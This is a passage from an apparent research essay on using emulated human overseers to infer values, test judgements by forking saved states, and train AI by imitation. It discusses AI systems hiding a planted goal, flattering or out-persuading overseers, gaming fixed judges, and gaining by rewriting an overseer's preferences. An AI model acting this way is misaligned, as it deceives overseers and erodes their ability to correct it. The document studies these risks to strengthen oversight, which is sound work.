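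Alice's thought process could reveal whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. Similarly, recordings might show that confident prose leads the reviewer's brain to represent an untested plan as tested. This false belief would be evidence for the first row of the table over the second.

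To draw either conclusion, someone has to know what the internal states mean. Alice's program is easy to follow because its variables have names like "card estimate", though these might be misleading, and neurons have no names at all. The forum post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes between seeing how a system's parts work together and knowing which parts are its beliefs, its preferences and its way of choosing actions. An emulation shows only how the parts work together. If two modules both take in observations and both feed into a third that selects actions, an analyst could call either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences". The analyst could also shrink both modules until they only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector, as in the fourth row. This last option is the simplest because it leaves fewer boundaries to specify.

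Solving this problem requires assuming more about people. The post suggests that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and that a sudden change in preferences usually comes with a personal crisis. In the example, assuming that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite eliminates the third row, and assuming that they want something eliminates the fourth.

The choice between the first two rows is harder because it depends on whether being won over by confident prose is a mistake or a taste. One plausible assumption is that an influence is a mistake if the person would disown it after learning about it, but no recording can show that this is the right standard. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call such assumptions normative.

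Everyone relies on assumptions like these to understand other people, and they mostly work. A language model has presumably learned many of them from human writing, so an AI might only need to be told to treat the findings of psychology as roughly true. It could apply the same assumptions to a biological overseer's writing and choices, which would make the brain data less valuable. A commenter on the post raised a deeper doubt, that preferences may be a description observers find useful, with no counterpart among the parts of the brain.

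### From a brain model to a utility function

MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to write computer code for the whole process of deriving a person's values from their brain. Its introduction, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The author adds in a comment that the brain models could likely also come from emulations.

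The first step is to find the decision algorithm that a brain implements, meaning an abstract procedure with beliefs, preferences and a way of choosing. A function translates each brain state into a state of this procedure. The translation is acceptable only if translating the starting state and then running the procedure always predicts the same decision as running the brain and then translating the result.

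Many translations might pass that test. According to an outline of the project, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the best procedure also summarises the brain's workings compactly, explains as much as possible, has coherent beliefs, and chooses suitable means to its ends. The introduction calls the preference for sensible beliefs and choices "charity". We normally interpret a friend's odd remark in the same way, by looking for a reading that makes sense.

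People care about things outside their own brains, so the procedure must also refer to those things. MetaEthical.AI starts with sensations that refer to themselves and builds other concepts from them, such as "the cause of this sensation".

The last step for a single brain is working out its rational utility function, which describes what the person would value after deciding better by their own standards. The program considers every way the person might go on thinking. It gives more weight to ways that better satisfy the person's own criteria for what to value and how to decide, and less to ways that change the person for unrelated reasons. Another rule combines the results for different people.

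Several of these steps depend on philosophical choices that brain data can't settle. The principle of charity rules out the interpretation that the reviewer wants unsafe plans, because two of the three verdicts go against that wish. But it may favour the interpretation that the reviewer enjoys confident prose over the one that the reviewer is misled by it, because only the second involves a mistake. The project's probable reply is that the reviewer also has standards about how to judge, and that one of them may be to ignore style. The program would then discount the taste for confident prose, provided that it had identified this standard correctly, which again depends on charity.

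A commenter on the outline asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." The author answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. The definition is clear, but people who think some values are mistaken, whatever their owner's criteria, would reject it. The rule for combining people's values is also a choice. The author agreed to change it after a commenter pointed out that it ranked outcomes but could not compare a middling outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst.

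No one could run the program on a brain. Its author describes the running time as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential". Automated tests covered about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones. The program's main use is to make the assumptions explicit, so that critics can point to the one they dispute.

### Evidence from AI models

Researchers can already read every weight and activation of a language model, and they have looked for goals and character traits in them. In an exercise Anthropic published in March 2025, one group trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this goal when asked. Four other teams, who knew only that something was wrong with the model, then tried to find the hidden goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

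This is good evidence that inside access helps, but the teams had advantages that an emulation's operator would lack. They could search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws, and no such archive exists for a person's upbringing. The experimenters had also planted the goal themselves, so they knew the right answer, whereas no one could check a claim about an overseer's values this way.

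Researchers working with Anthropic found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Pushing the activations along the sycophancy direction makes the model flatter its users more. Pushing them the opposite way makes it flatter users less, but sometimes also reduces its general ability. To find a direction, the researchers first had to describe the trait in words and collect answers that did and didn't show it. The method can therefore show where a model represents a trait that someone already has in mind, but it can't list everything the model values.

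Explaining how a network reaches its answers is harder, even when the network is tiny. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to report whether exactly one of two inputs was true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible part of it. They considered only two candidate algorithms and found that the network perfectly implemented both. Each algorithm also matched several different parts of the network. The main test for a match was to change an internal value and see whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted, which is more demanding than just watching the network run.

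The acceptable translations in MetaEthical.AI have to meet nearly the same requirement as the explanations that Méloux and colleagues tested. If six hidden neurons allow several incompatible explanations, then billions of neurons surely allow many more, and the choice among them has to depend mostly on the other criteria, such as compactness and charity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for artificial networks, which is that under reasonable assumptions one can match any network to any algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, because they hypothesize that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow without that restriction, and nobody knows what restriction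 would be right for a brain.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it. That is true for many engineering purposes, but not for learning someone's values. All four explanations of the reviewer predict the same verdicts, yet an AI would act differently depending on which one it followed.

### Questioning and altering the person

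An emulation's operator can experiment on the brain as well as read it. Jonas and Kording remark that a good guess about a brain's structure would be "reasonably easy to test". An operator could test such guesses about an emulated person by asking questions, changing what the person reads, or switching off groups of simulated neurons.

Suppose the operator suspects that the reviewer is misled by confident prose, and switches off the neurons that respond to it. The reviewer then rejects the untested plan. This confirms that the prose changed the decision, but it doesn't show whether the prose had misled the reviewer or the reviewer had simply enjoyed it, since we would expect the same result under either of the first two rows of the table.

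*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) explains why further experiments also have difficulty separating preferences from biases. In its example, a person bids for chocolate after hearing a random number, and the bid drifts toward that number. This could be a bias, or the person could enjoy naming a price close to the last number they heard. Someone who seems to prefer milk chocolate might really prefer dark but be swayed by the seller calling the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour". Armstrong lists six combinations of preference and bias that produce identical bids.

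One could let the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys matching numbers should choose a low one, to get that pleasure while paying little, whereas a biased bidder might choose the price they had already planned to bid, to cancel the effect. Choosing the planned price would seem to settle the question in favor of bias, but it could also be explained by adding another odd desire, such as a wish to name one's true price when asked. We dismiss this explanation because we already know that people want money and rarely have desires like that. An AI would need the same knowledge to be persuaded by the experiment.

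So experiments can test a guess about someone's values only with the help of assumptions about people, but many of the necessary assumptions are true and uncontroversial. An operator who grants them can rule out most explanations of the reviewer's behavior and ask the reviewer about the rest. After the neurons are back on, the operator can explain what happened and ask which of the two verdicts the reviewer stands by. The emulated reviewer can see what they decided without the influence of style. A biological reviewer could answer a question about style too, but would have to guess what that decision would have been.

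The answer may still depend on how the operator asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their values. The operator could run several forks of the reviewer from a saved state to test how stable the answer is, but if half of them change their minds, someone must still decide which half to believe.

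Altering an emulation is also dangerous if the AI in training has any influence over it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI trying to satisfy a person's preferences can gain by overwriting them. Suppose it would score 5 for serving the overseer's present values. It could instead change the overseer into someone who wants something very easy to provide. It would then score 100 if the new wishes count as the overseer's real values, and 4.5 if the old ones still do. Even if the AI gives the new wishes only a 1% chance of counting, its expected score is

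0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.46

which is more than 5. With a biological overseer, the AI would have to rely on persuasion, drugs or surgery. With an emulation, it would only need permission to edit a file, so the operator should never give the AI that permission or let it propose the alterations.

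## Repeating an overseer's judgement from a saved state

The operator of an emulation can test the same person again from the same saved state, as Salamon suggested, whereas a biological reviewer can read an argument for the first time only once.

### Two versions of one plan

Suppose an AI proposes new control software for a power grid and writes ten pages in favour of it. The operator briefs the emulated overseer and saves a snapshot before the overseer reads them. An editor with no stake in the decision, who could be a person or another AI, rewrites the AI's pages as a plain list of the same facts. One fork of the snapshot reads the AI's pages, another reads the list, and each scores the proposal from 0 to 100 and approves or rejects it. If only the fork that read the AI's pages approves, the operator should find out why before acting on the approval.

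This works only if both versions contain the same facts. If the editor leaves out a successful trial at a small power station, the forks may disagree for a good reason. Tests that change one thing at a time are easier to interpret. Of the changes in the table, the failed trial should affect the verdict, but order, tiredness and praise should not.

| Test | One fork | The other fork | What a different verdict suggests |
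|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Reads the benefits first | Reads the risks first | Whatever came first weighed too heavily |
| Fatigue | Starts from a snapshot taken in the morning | Starts from a snapshot taken after ten hours of reviewing | The overseer's standards change with tiredness |
| Flattery | Reads the case as the AI wrote it | Reads it without a sentence praising the overseer | The praise influenced the verdict |
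| Missing information | Reads the case as the AI wrote it | Also reads about a failed trial that the AI left out | The AI won approval by leaving something out |

The fatigue test does not fully isolate fatigue, because the evening fork also remembers the day's other cases and may be comparing the plan with them. The missing-information test requires somebody to discover what the AI left out, though a second AI assigned to criticize the plan could do much of the searching. Some tests involve deceiving a fork, for instance about who wrote the plan, and would need the person's consent.

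Engineers can already run all of these tests except the fatigue test on an AI judge for a few cents, and with an emulation they could run the tests on a human being.

### How many forks a test needs

The effect of presentation may be small compared with the differences between people. Suppose praise raises scores by one point on average, and different reviewers' scores for the same plan have a standard deviation of 20. With biological reviewers, an experimenter has to show the version with praise to one group and the version without it to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

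n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

people, where s is the standard deviation, d is the shift, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). With s = 20 and d = 1, that is about 6,270 people in each group.

Forks of one person are equally strict, so s measures only how much that person's repeated answers vary. If s is 5, the formula gives about 390 pairs of forks. This is a sixteenth of the earlier number, because s is a quarter as large and the number of pairs is proportional to its square.

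Experimenters can get much of this gain without emulation. They can ask biological reviewers for a score after a short neutral summary, show half of them the version with praise, and then adjust the final scores for the earlier ones. If the two scores correlate at 0.9, each group needs only about 1,190 people. However, having already given a score may make these reviewers harder to sway than people reading the case for the first time.

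Running 390 pairs of forks for half an hour each would cost about $780,000 on the middle estimate of computing costs, or $8 to $31 million at the forum post's prices. Half an hour from each of 2,380 biological experts would cost $480,000 to $600,000, though few specialities have that many experts.

Comparing forks of one person shows how praise affects that person, which is what the operator needs to know if the person is the overseer, but the result may not hold for anyone else. To estimate the effect on people in general, the operator would need to fork many people, and would need more pairs of forks in total if praise affects some of them much more than others.

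If the software is deterministic, one pair of forks is enough. The forks differ only in the sentence of praise, so the difference between their scores is exactly the effect of that sentence on this person in this state. The same sentence might have no effect an hour later, when the person is in another mood.

Even an exactly measured effect can mislead when a case is close. Small disturbances can grow in a system as complicated as a brain, so changing a comma might be enough to turn a narrow approval into a narrow rejection. The operator also needs to test pairs that differ only trivially, such as by a synonym or a line break. If those differences flip the verdict as often as the praise does, the overseer is undecided. For yes-or-no verdicts, the operator needs about 385 forks with each version to detect reliably that praise has raised the approval rate from 50% to 60%.

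### How consistent people are

The value of these tests depends on how easily irrelevant things change people's judgements. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets of the kind engineers use to train chat models and found people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another, scoring how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently.

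Those examples are extreme, but milder ones were common. Raters who saw two requests with the same meaning but different wording gave scores more than 30 points apart 17% of the time, though this figure comes from only three pairs. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority's view of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests, because the inconsistent raters had also given lower harm scores. They see this as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. The scale may partly explain the link, since someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

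People are not much more consistent when choosing between two answers, the usual task in training reward models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, researchers asked which of two recorded voices sounded more honest, and played some pairs twice without telling the listeners. Listeners gave the same answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. By contrast, when people in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two AI answers were and then saw the same pair in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 of a point on a five-point scale. However, rating similarity is probably easier than saying which answer is better.

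Trained experts do better on work they know well. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints each that they had compared seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions overall, but only about 70% on comparisons they had called difficult. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners repeated 68% of their conclusions exactly and completely reversed them in 1% of cases. Most of the other conclusions moved one step on the scale of certainty.

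Time seems to explain little of the fingerprint examiners' inconsistency. They repeated their own decision about whether a print was clear enough to use 92% of the time when they saw it again within days, and 90% of the time after seven months. Each casino visitor's guesses, by contrast, became much less alike over a few weeks. Ulery and colleagues think many of the changed decisions were borderline cases in which the examiner had to give a definite answer. Forks from one snapshot would probably be inconsistent in the same way if the simulated neurons are noisy.

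An operator could save money by repeating only the doubtful cases. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) used data from diagnosticians who had rated the same mammograms or images of the lower spine twice. The diagnosticians were more likely to reverse themselves on cases that divided their colleagues, and they were less confident about those cases from the start, even though they didn't know that others disagreed. An overseer's doubt can therefore help the operator choose which cases to repeat. But it is a poor guide when an AI has written the case, because persuasive text may remove the doubt. The operator should therefore also repeat a random sample of the confident verdicts.

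Repeating a judgement catches some mistakes. When Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints they had wrongly judged to come from different fingers, the examiners repeated only 30% of those errors. A different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%, so a second person is the better check, which is consistent with the formulas for panels of copies. The examiners also made new errors on pairs they had previously got right, and their overall error rate did not improve.

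Asking the overseer whether the praise made a difference would be easier, but people are unreliable at explaining their own choices. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people who rated AI answers did not notice when the researchers swapped their choice for the one they had rejected. Reward models trained on such unstable labels looked normal on the usual measures. Comparing a pair of forks shows the effect of the praise without relying on anyone's account of it.

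Starting each case from a saved state would also spare the overseer some of the decline in attention and skill that comes with the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who approve an AI agent's actions all day stop paying attention to what they approve, and that relying on AI erodes the skills they need to catch its mistakes. It also notes that people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. A fork that starts fresh for each case would still be influenced in this way, but the operator could measure the effect by having another fork write down a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation.

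### Persuasion by current AI

An AI arguing for its own plan influences an overseer more than a change of wording does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

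The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people initially opposed to the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, which used real money, the AI raised the average gift to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible pound. Professional fundraisers who had worked for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

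Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies that averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited its replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

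A useful paired test would have one fork of the overseer read the AI's whole case and another read a version without the claims that a fact-checker could not confirm. A third fork could read only the ten most important claims, to show whether the overseer was responding to the strength of the case or to its length.

The effect may be smaller for overseers. The participants were survey-takers with no duty to find fault, and a professional reviewer who expects to be misled might be harder to persuade. Knowing more about the topic helped only a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among the less informed.

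Slow, hidden influence looks much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports on 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

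The small effect of hidden persuasion is only mildly reassuring, because an overseer's job is to read AI-written arguments, which more closely resembles the open conversation. The result also shows how hard small effects are to measure in biological people. By the formula above, a simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. An influence of that size, repeated in the same direction over hundreds of decisions, could matter a good deal without ever showing up in an ordinary experiment. If forks' answers varied a quarter as much as different people's, about 850 pairs of forks would be enough to detect it.

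### Judging again after living with the result

A person may approve something sincerely and regret it later. In the longer version of the test, a fork gives a verdict, spends time in a simulated world where the plan has gone ahead, and then judges the plan again. A fork of the power-grid reviewer might work for three simulated months as an engineer in a control room that uses the new software. Another fork should spend those months with the old software, because people's opinions change over three months anyway.

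Researchers have tried a much simpler version for chatbots that give advice. *RLHS* (2025) describes a procedure in which a user acts on a chatbot's suggestion, such as by buying a product, and a second model simulates whether the product meets the user's needs. The evaluator, who can be a person or an AI, rates the chatbot only after this simulation, because a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction can do well by raising people's expectations, whether or not the product is good.

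The simulated outcome is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Suppose the grid software fails during a heatwave when two particular power lines are down. The fork will experience that failure only if the simulated world includes those conditions and reproduces the software's response correctly. Engineers who could build that simulation could find the fault directly, without having a person live in it. If the company that made the AI on trial also made the world model, the model might contain the same errors as the AI, and the fork would then spend three months in a world where the plan works as the AI said it would.

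The test is more useful when the uncertainty is about the person. Someone who likes an assistant that agrees with everything may be tired of it after a month, and no engineer could predict that from the assistant's code. The result still needs interpreting, because a fork that rates the assistant higher after three months may have discovered its merits or merely got used to its faults.

An operator could also let a fork spend a few months on other things and then ask for its judgement again. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, no effect on giving remained after about four and a half months. If the fork no longer approves, the operator has reason to doubt the fork's approval just after reading the AI's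 case, though it may also have forgotten some good arguments.

At the forum post's hourly prices, three simulated months would cost about $44 million to $175 million per fork, and even at the post's top speed they would take 18 days. They would also need an emulation that can form memories. A biological reviewer can take three months to reconsider a decision, and many important decisions could be delayed that long.

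### Training against an unchanging judge

Paired tests can show that one piece of writing influenced one verdict. During training, an AI makes an enormous number of attempts to please the same judge, which makes the saved state a weakness as well as a strength.

The standard evidence is a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises. A fixed reward model replaced human judges, and its scores counted as the true scores. Gao and colleagues fitted other reward models to its choices, trained an AI against those, and tracked the true score as the AI moved away from its original behaviour. The true score at first rose with the square root of this distance, so twice the improvement took four times the distance. It then fell, although the AI was still being trained to raise its score from the fitted models. The survey *Reward Hacking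 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same problem in training methods without a separate reward model, and in systems that generate many answers and pick the one with the highest score.

This evidence applies to emulated overseers by analogy. Gao's AI exploited the gap between the judge and an imperfect copy of the judge's preferences. An operator with plenty of forks could narrow that gap by collecting more verdicts, but what the overseer approves would still differ from what is good, and an AI can exploit that difference in the same way. A closer parallel is the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model learned to write wrong answers that an unchanging AI judge accepted. Nobody has run the equivalent with a human judge, partly because no human can give that many verdicts without changing.

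A judge's errors do harm in training when they favour something that training can easily produce more of. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a measure that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Training on it does no harm, because the ranking of the answers is still correct. In one case that the paper cites, however, a change to an AI's instructions raised the measured agreement between its reasons and the expected ones from 23% to 80%. The AI had begun to copy the expected wording, and it was no more precise at identifying defects. A judge's weakness for praise is dangerous in the same way, because an AI can add praise to almost anything.

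A biological reviewer who discovers that a confident summary concealed a fault will be more suspicious of the next one, but a fork restarted from a snapshot saved before the discovery will believe the summary every time. The operator can correct this by showing the overseer how the trick worked, letting them practise on a few examples, and saving a new snapshot. The old snapshot is still worth keeping, because if its forks approve an AI's new plans more often than forks from the new snapshot do, the AI is probably still using the trick. The operator would also have to check that the warned overseer still accepts sound plans, because someone who has seen many deceptions may start to suspect them where there are none.

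Lowering the AI's reward during training whenever the fork that read its pages disagrees with the fork that read the plain list would discourage flattery and ornate prose. It would also encourage the AI to influence the overseer through whatever survives the editing, especially the choice of facts, since a plain list of misleadingly selected facts misleads both forks equally. At least some of the paired tests should therefore have no effect on the AI's reward. The operator could use them only to check the finished system, with forks from snapshots that played no part in its training.

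### When the forks disagree

An operator cannot tell from a disagreement between two forks which of them is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the people it had argued into the theory trusted AI more afterwards than those it had argued out of it. Two forks who had these opposing conversations would disagree, and both would probably feel they had learned something.

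Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories. Fact-checking therefore put the false side at a disadvantage, which comparing verdicts can't do. An operator who can use only one safeguard should probably choose fact-checking, which is also available to biological overseers.

The operator also shouldn't discard every approval that depends on presentation. A clear explanation can help an overseer follow a correct argument that they would have missed in a list of facts, so the fork that read the AI's pages may have understood the plan better. If every version of the case wins approval, the operator has ruled out the influences that the versions varied, but the person may still bring the same bias to all of them.

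The operator can at least find out what caused the disagreement. Suppose the AI's pages contain 300 sentences that are not in the plain list. The operator gives a new fork the list with half of those sentences added, and sees whether the fork approves. If it does, the next fork gets the list with half of the added sentences. If it doesn't, the next fork gets the list with half of the remaining sentences instead. When a single sentence is responsible and the software is deterministic, nine forks are enough to find it. Real cases will be harder, because several sentences may win approval only in combination. If the search finds a test result that the editor had overlooked, the approval may be sound, but if it finds a compliment, the operator can discount the approval.

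## Training an AI to imitate an emulated person

In imitation learning, engineers record a person at work, train the AI to predict the person's next action, and then let it act on its own predictions. Because the AI is not trained to raise a score, training does not reward it for praising the overseer unless the person would have done the same. The method takes a lot of the person's time, but forks of an emulated person can work through as many cases as the operator can pay for.

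The main reason to imitate a person who already runs as software is to save money. The forum post estimates that an imitator the size of a leading language model could make the person's decisions for less than a thousandth of the price of running the emulation. The imitator could also replace most of the forks in a scheme such as HCH.

### How small mistakes grow

Suppose an AI has learned to audit software from recordings of an emulated auditor. An audit takes 1,000 steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and in situations like the recorded ones the AI picks a wrong action once in 10,000 steps. In one audit, it opens the wrong file at step 40. The auditor never made this mistake, so the recordings don't show how to notice it and go back. The AI's next action is then likely to be wrong too, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

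Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. There are T chances to go wrong, and one wrong step can spoil up to T others. For the audit, the bound is

1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 mistakes

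This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. In a sequence-prediction problem that Ross and colleagues cite, the same numbers give about 47 mistakes.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers first train the AI on recordings of the teacher, then let it do the task alone and record every situation it gets into. The teacher says what they would have done in each of those situations. The engineers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the AI on all of it, and repeat, keeping the version that does best in tests. In the example, the auditor would see the wrong file open at step 40 and say to close it, and the retrained AI would have learned to recover.

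With DAgger, the bound on the extra cost grows with uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action could cost if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. If each wrong action costs only one mistake, u is 1 and the bound for the audit is

1 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 mistakes

The theorem also allows a fixed number of extra mistakes, however long the task is, so 0.1 is not a forecast. If the AI can do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of the program, u could be close to 1,000, which would bring the bound back to about 100. The error rate is also now measured on the situations the AI gets itself into, some of which will be strange, so 0.0001 may be hard to reach. With limited data, the guarantee requires a number of practice runs that grows with T², roughly a million for this audit.

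Plain imitation may also be better than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed a version that penalises the AI more heavily the less probability it gave to what the teacher did. They proved that the number of recordings it needs can grow in proportion to T, and that DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. This requires that the AI be able to represent the teacher exactly, and that the teacher follow one fixed rule and always do the same thing in the same situation. If the teacher's choices vary, the number can grow with T² again.

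An emulation run without random noise is closer to that ideal teacher than a biological person is, but nobody knows whether an AI could represent a whole person exactly. Foster and colleagues think corrections from the teacher probably help in practice, in ways their theory is too coarse to capture.

### Tired teachers and fresh forks

DAgger demands a lot of human teachers. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the teacher has usually been another algorithm, because relabelling everything a robot does is too much work for a person. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) adds that the workload can tire experts and worsen the results.

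People also give worse answers when their answers have no visible effect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) taught a car to weave between parked cars. In ordinary DAgger, the human driver steers while the AI may be in control, so the car often doesn't respond as the driver expects, which can change how the driver steers. The AI's performance became unstable in later rounds, as it controlled the car more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels had got worse. They got better results by letting the driver take over whenever the car seemed in danger, and training only on those recoveries. But this requires a person who can spot danger quickly, which an auditor often can't do.

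Forks would avoid much of this. The operator could start a fresh fork for each situation, so that no fork labels more than a few. If the whole task runs on a computer, the operator can also restore the AI's exact situation at step 40 and let the fork take over from there. The fork sees the effect of each action, and the AI can learn from the whole recovery. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act partly from memory and may respond differently to the same situation the second time. Forks from one snapshot would be more consistent because they have the same memories. But each fork has to catch up on what the AI has already done, like the players in the programming relay.

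Suppose the audit needs 20 rounds of 100 practice runs, for a total of two million decisions. At a minute each, they would take about 33,000 hours. Emulated teachers would cost $67 million on the middle estimate of computing costs, or $0.7 to $2.7 billion at the forum post's prices. Seventeen biological experts could do the work in a year for $13 to $17 million in total. The operator could save money by asking for help less often. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes a method in which the robot asks only when the situation is new to it or when it seems likely to fail.

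AI developers already use on-policy distillation, a method related to DAgger in which the teacher is an AI. The student model writes its own answers, and a stronger model scores them during training (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested letting the teacher take over late in the student's attempts, at the points where the two disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the student had. This is a reason to let forks take over from the AI as well as comment on its work.

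In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher model was the least effective at training a small student model, apparently because its reasoning was too different from the student's. An AI that reasons very differently from people might have similar trouble learning from an emulated person.

DAgger also assumes that the teacher is right. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that teachers make mistakes, and that many actions can only be judged right or wrong later. If an auditor's bad advice at step 300 causes a failure at step 900, the AI will already have learned the advice. An operator with spare forks could let each correction play out to the end and discard those that led to failure.

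### Matching the brain as well as the behaviour

Two systems can act alike in every recorded case for different reasons, then act differently in a new one. A stronger version of imitation therefore trains the AI's internal states to match the person's brain as well. Engineers add a second error to the usual one and train the AI to reduce

behaviour error + w × brain error

The brain error is large if a simple readout of the AI's activations predicts the person's brain activity badly, and w sets how much this error counts. The AI has to predict the brain activity, whereas an AI rewarded by a brain signal would gain from causing more of it. Mineault and colleagues also suggest training a language model to produce hidden "brain tokens" that represent a person's brain activity during a hard task, and then use them to write its answer.

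It is unclear whether brain recordings from biological people are useful enough to justify collecting them. Mineault and colleagues report that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second and many other kinds of behaviour carry at most 10. Systems that decode handwriting, speech or cursor movements from electrodes in or on the brain extract about 7 to 13 bits per second. An emulation would remove the limits of electrodes because the operator could record every simulated neuron, though most of that data might be unrelated to the person's values.

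Researchers have tried the method on moral judgement once, with small models. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of people who had read about harmful, accidental or neutral acts and rated how wrong the acts were. They fine-tuned four language models, the largest with 864 million parameters, on the scans, on a set of ethics questions, or on both. They then used activations from three of the models to predict brain activity in held-out scans, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

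The match did not improve significantly. For the largest model, the correlation was 0.271 before fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both scans and ethics questions, and it fell to 0.237 when the model was trained on the scans first. Adding the scans also didn't make the models better at the ethics questions. Mineault and colleagues think the experiment may have had too little data, which is plausible. An emulation could supply far more, so this result is weak evidence about whether the method would work with one.

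In a later experiment, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) changed how well three small language models predicted brain scans. The scans came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. They trained some versions of the models to predict the scans well and others to predict them badly, while keeping their ability to predict text. Control versions were trained like those made to predict badly, but with the scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other language skills, the versions trained to predict the scans badly generally did worse than the controls, and those trained to predict them well did better.

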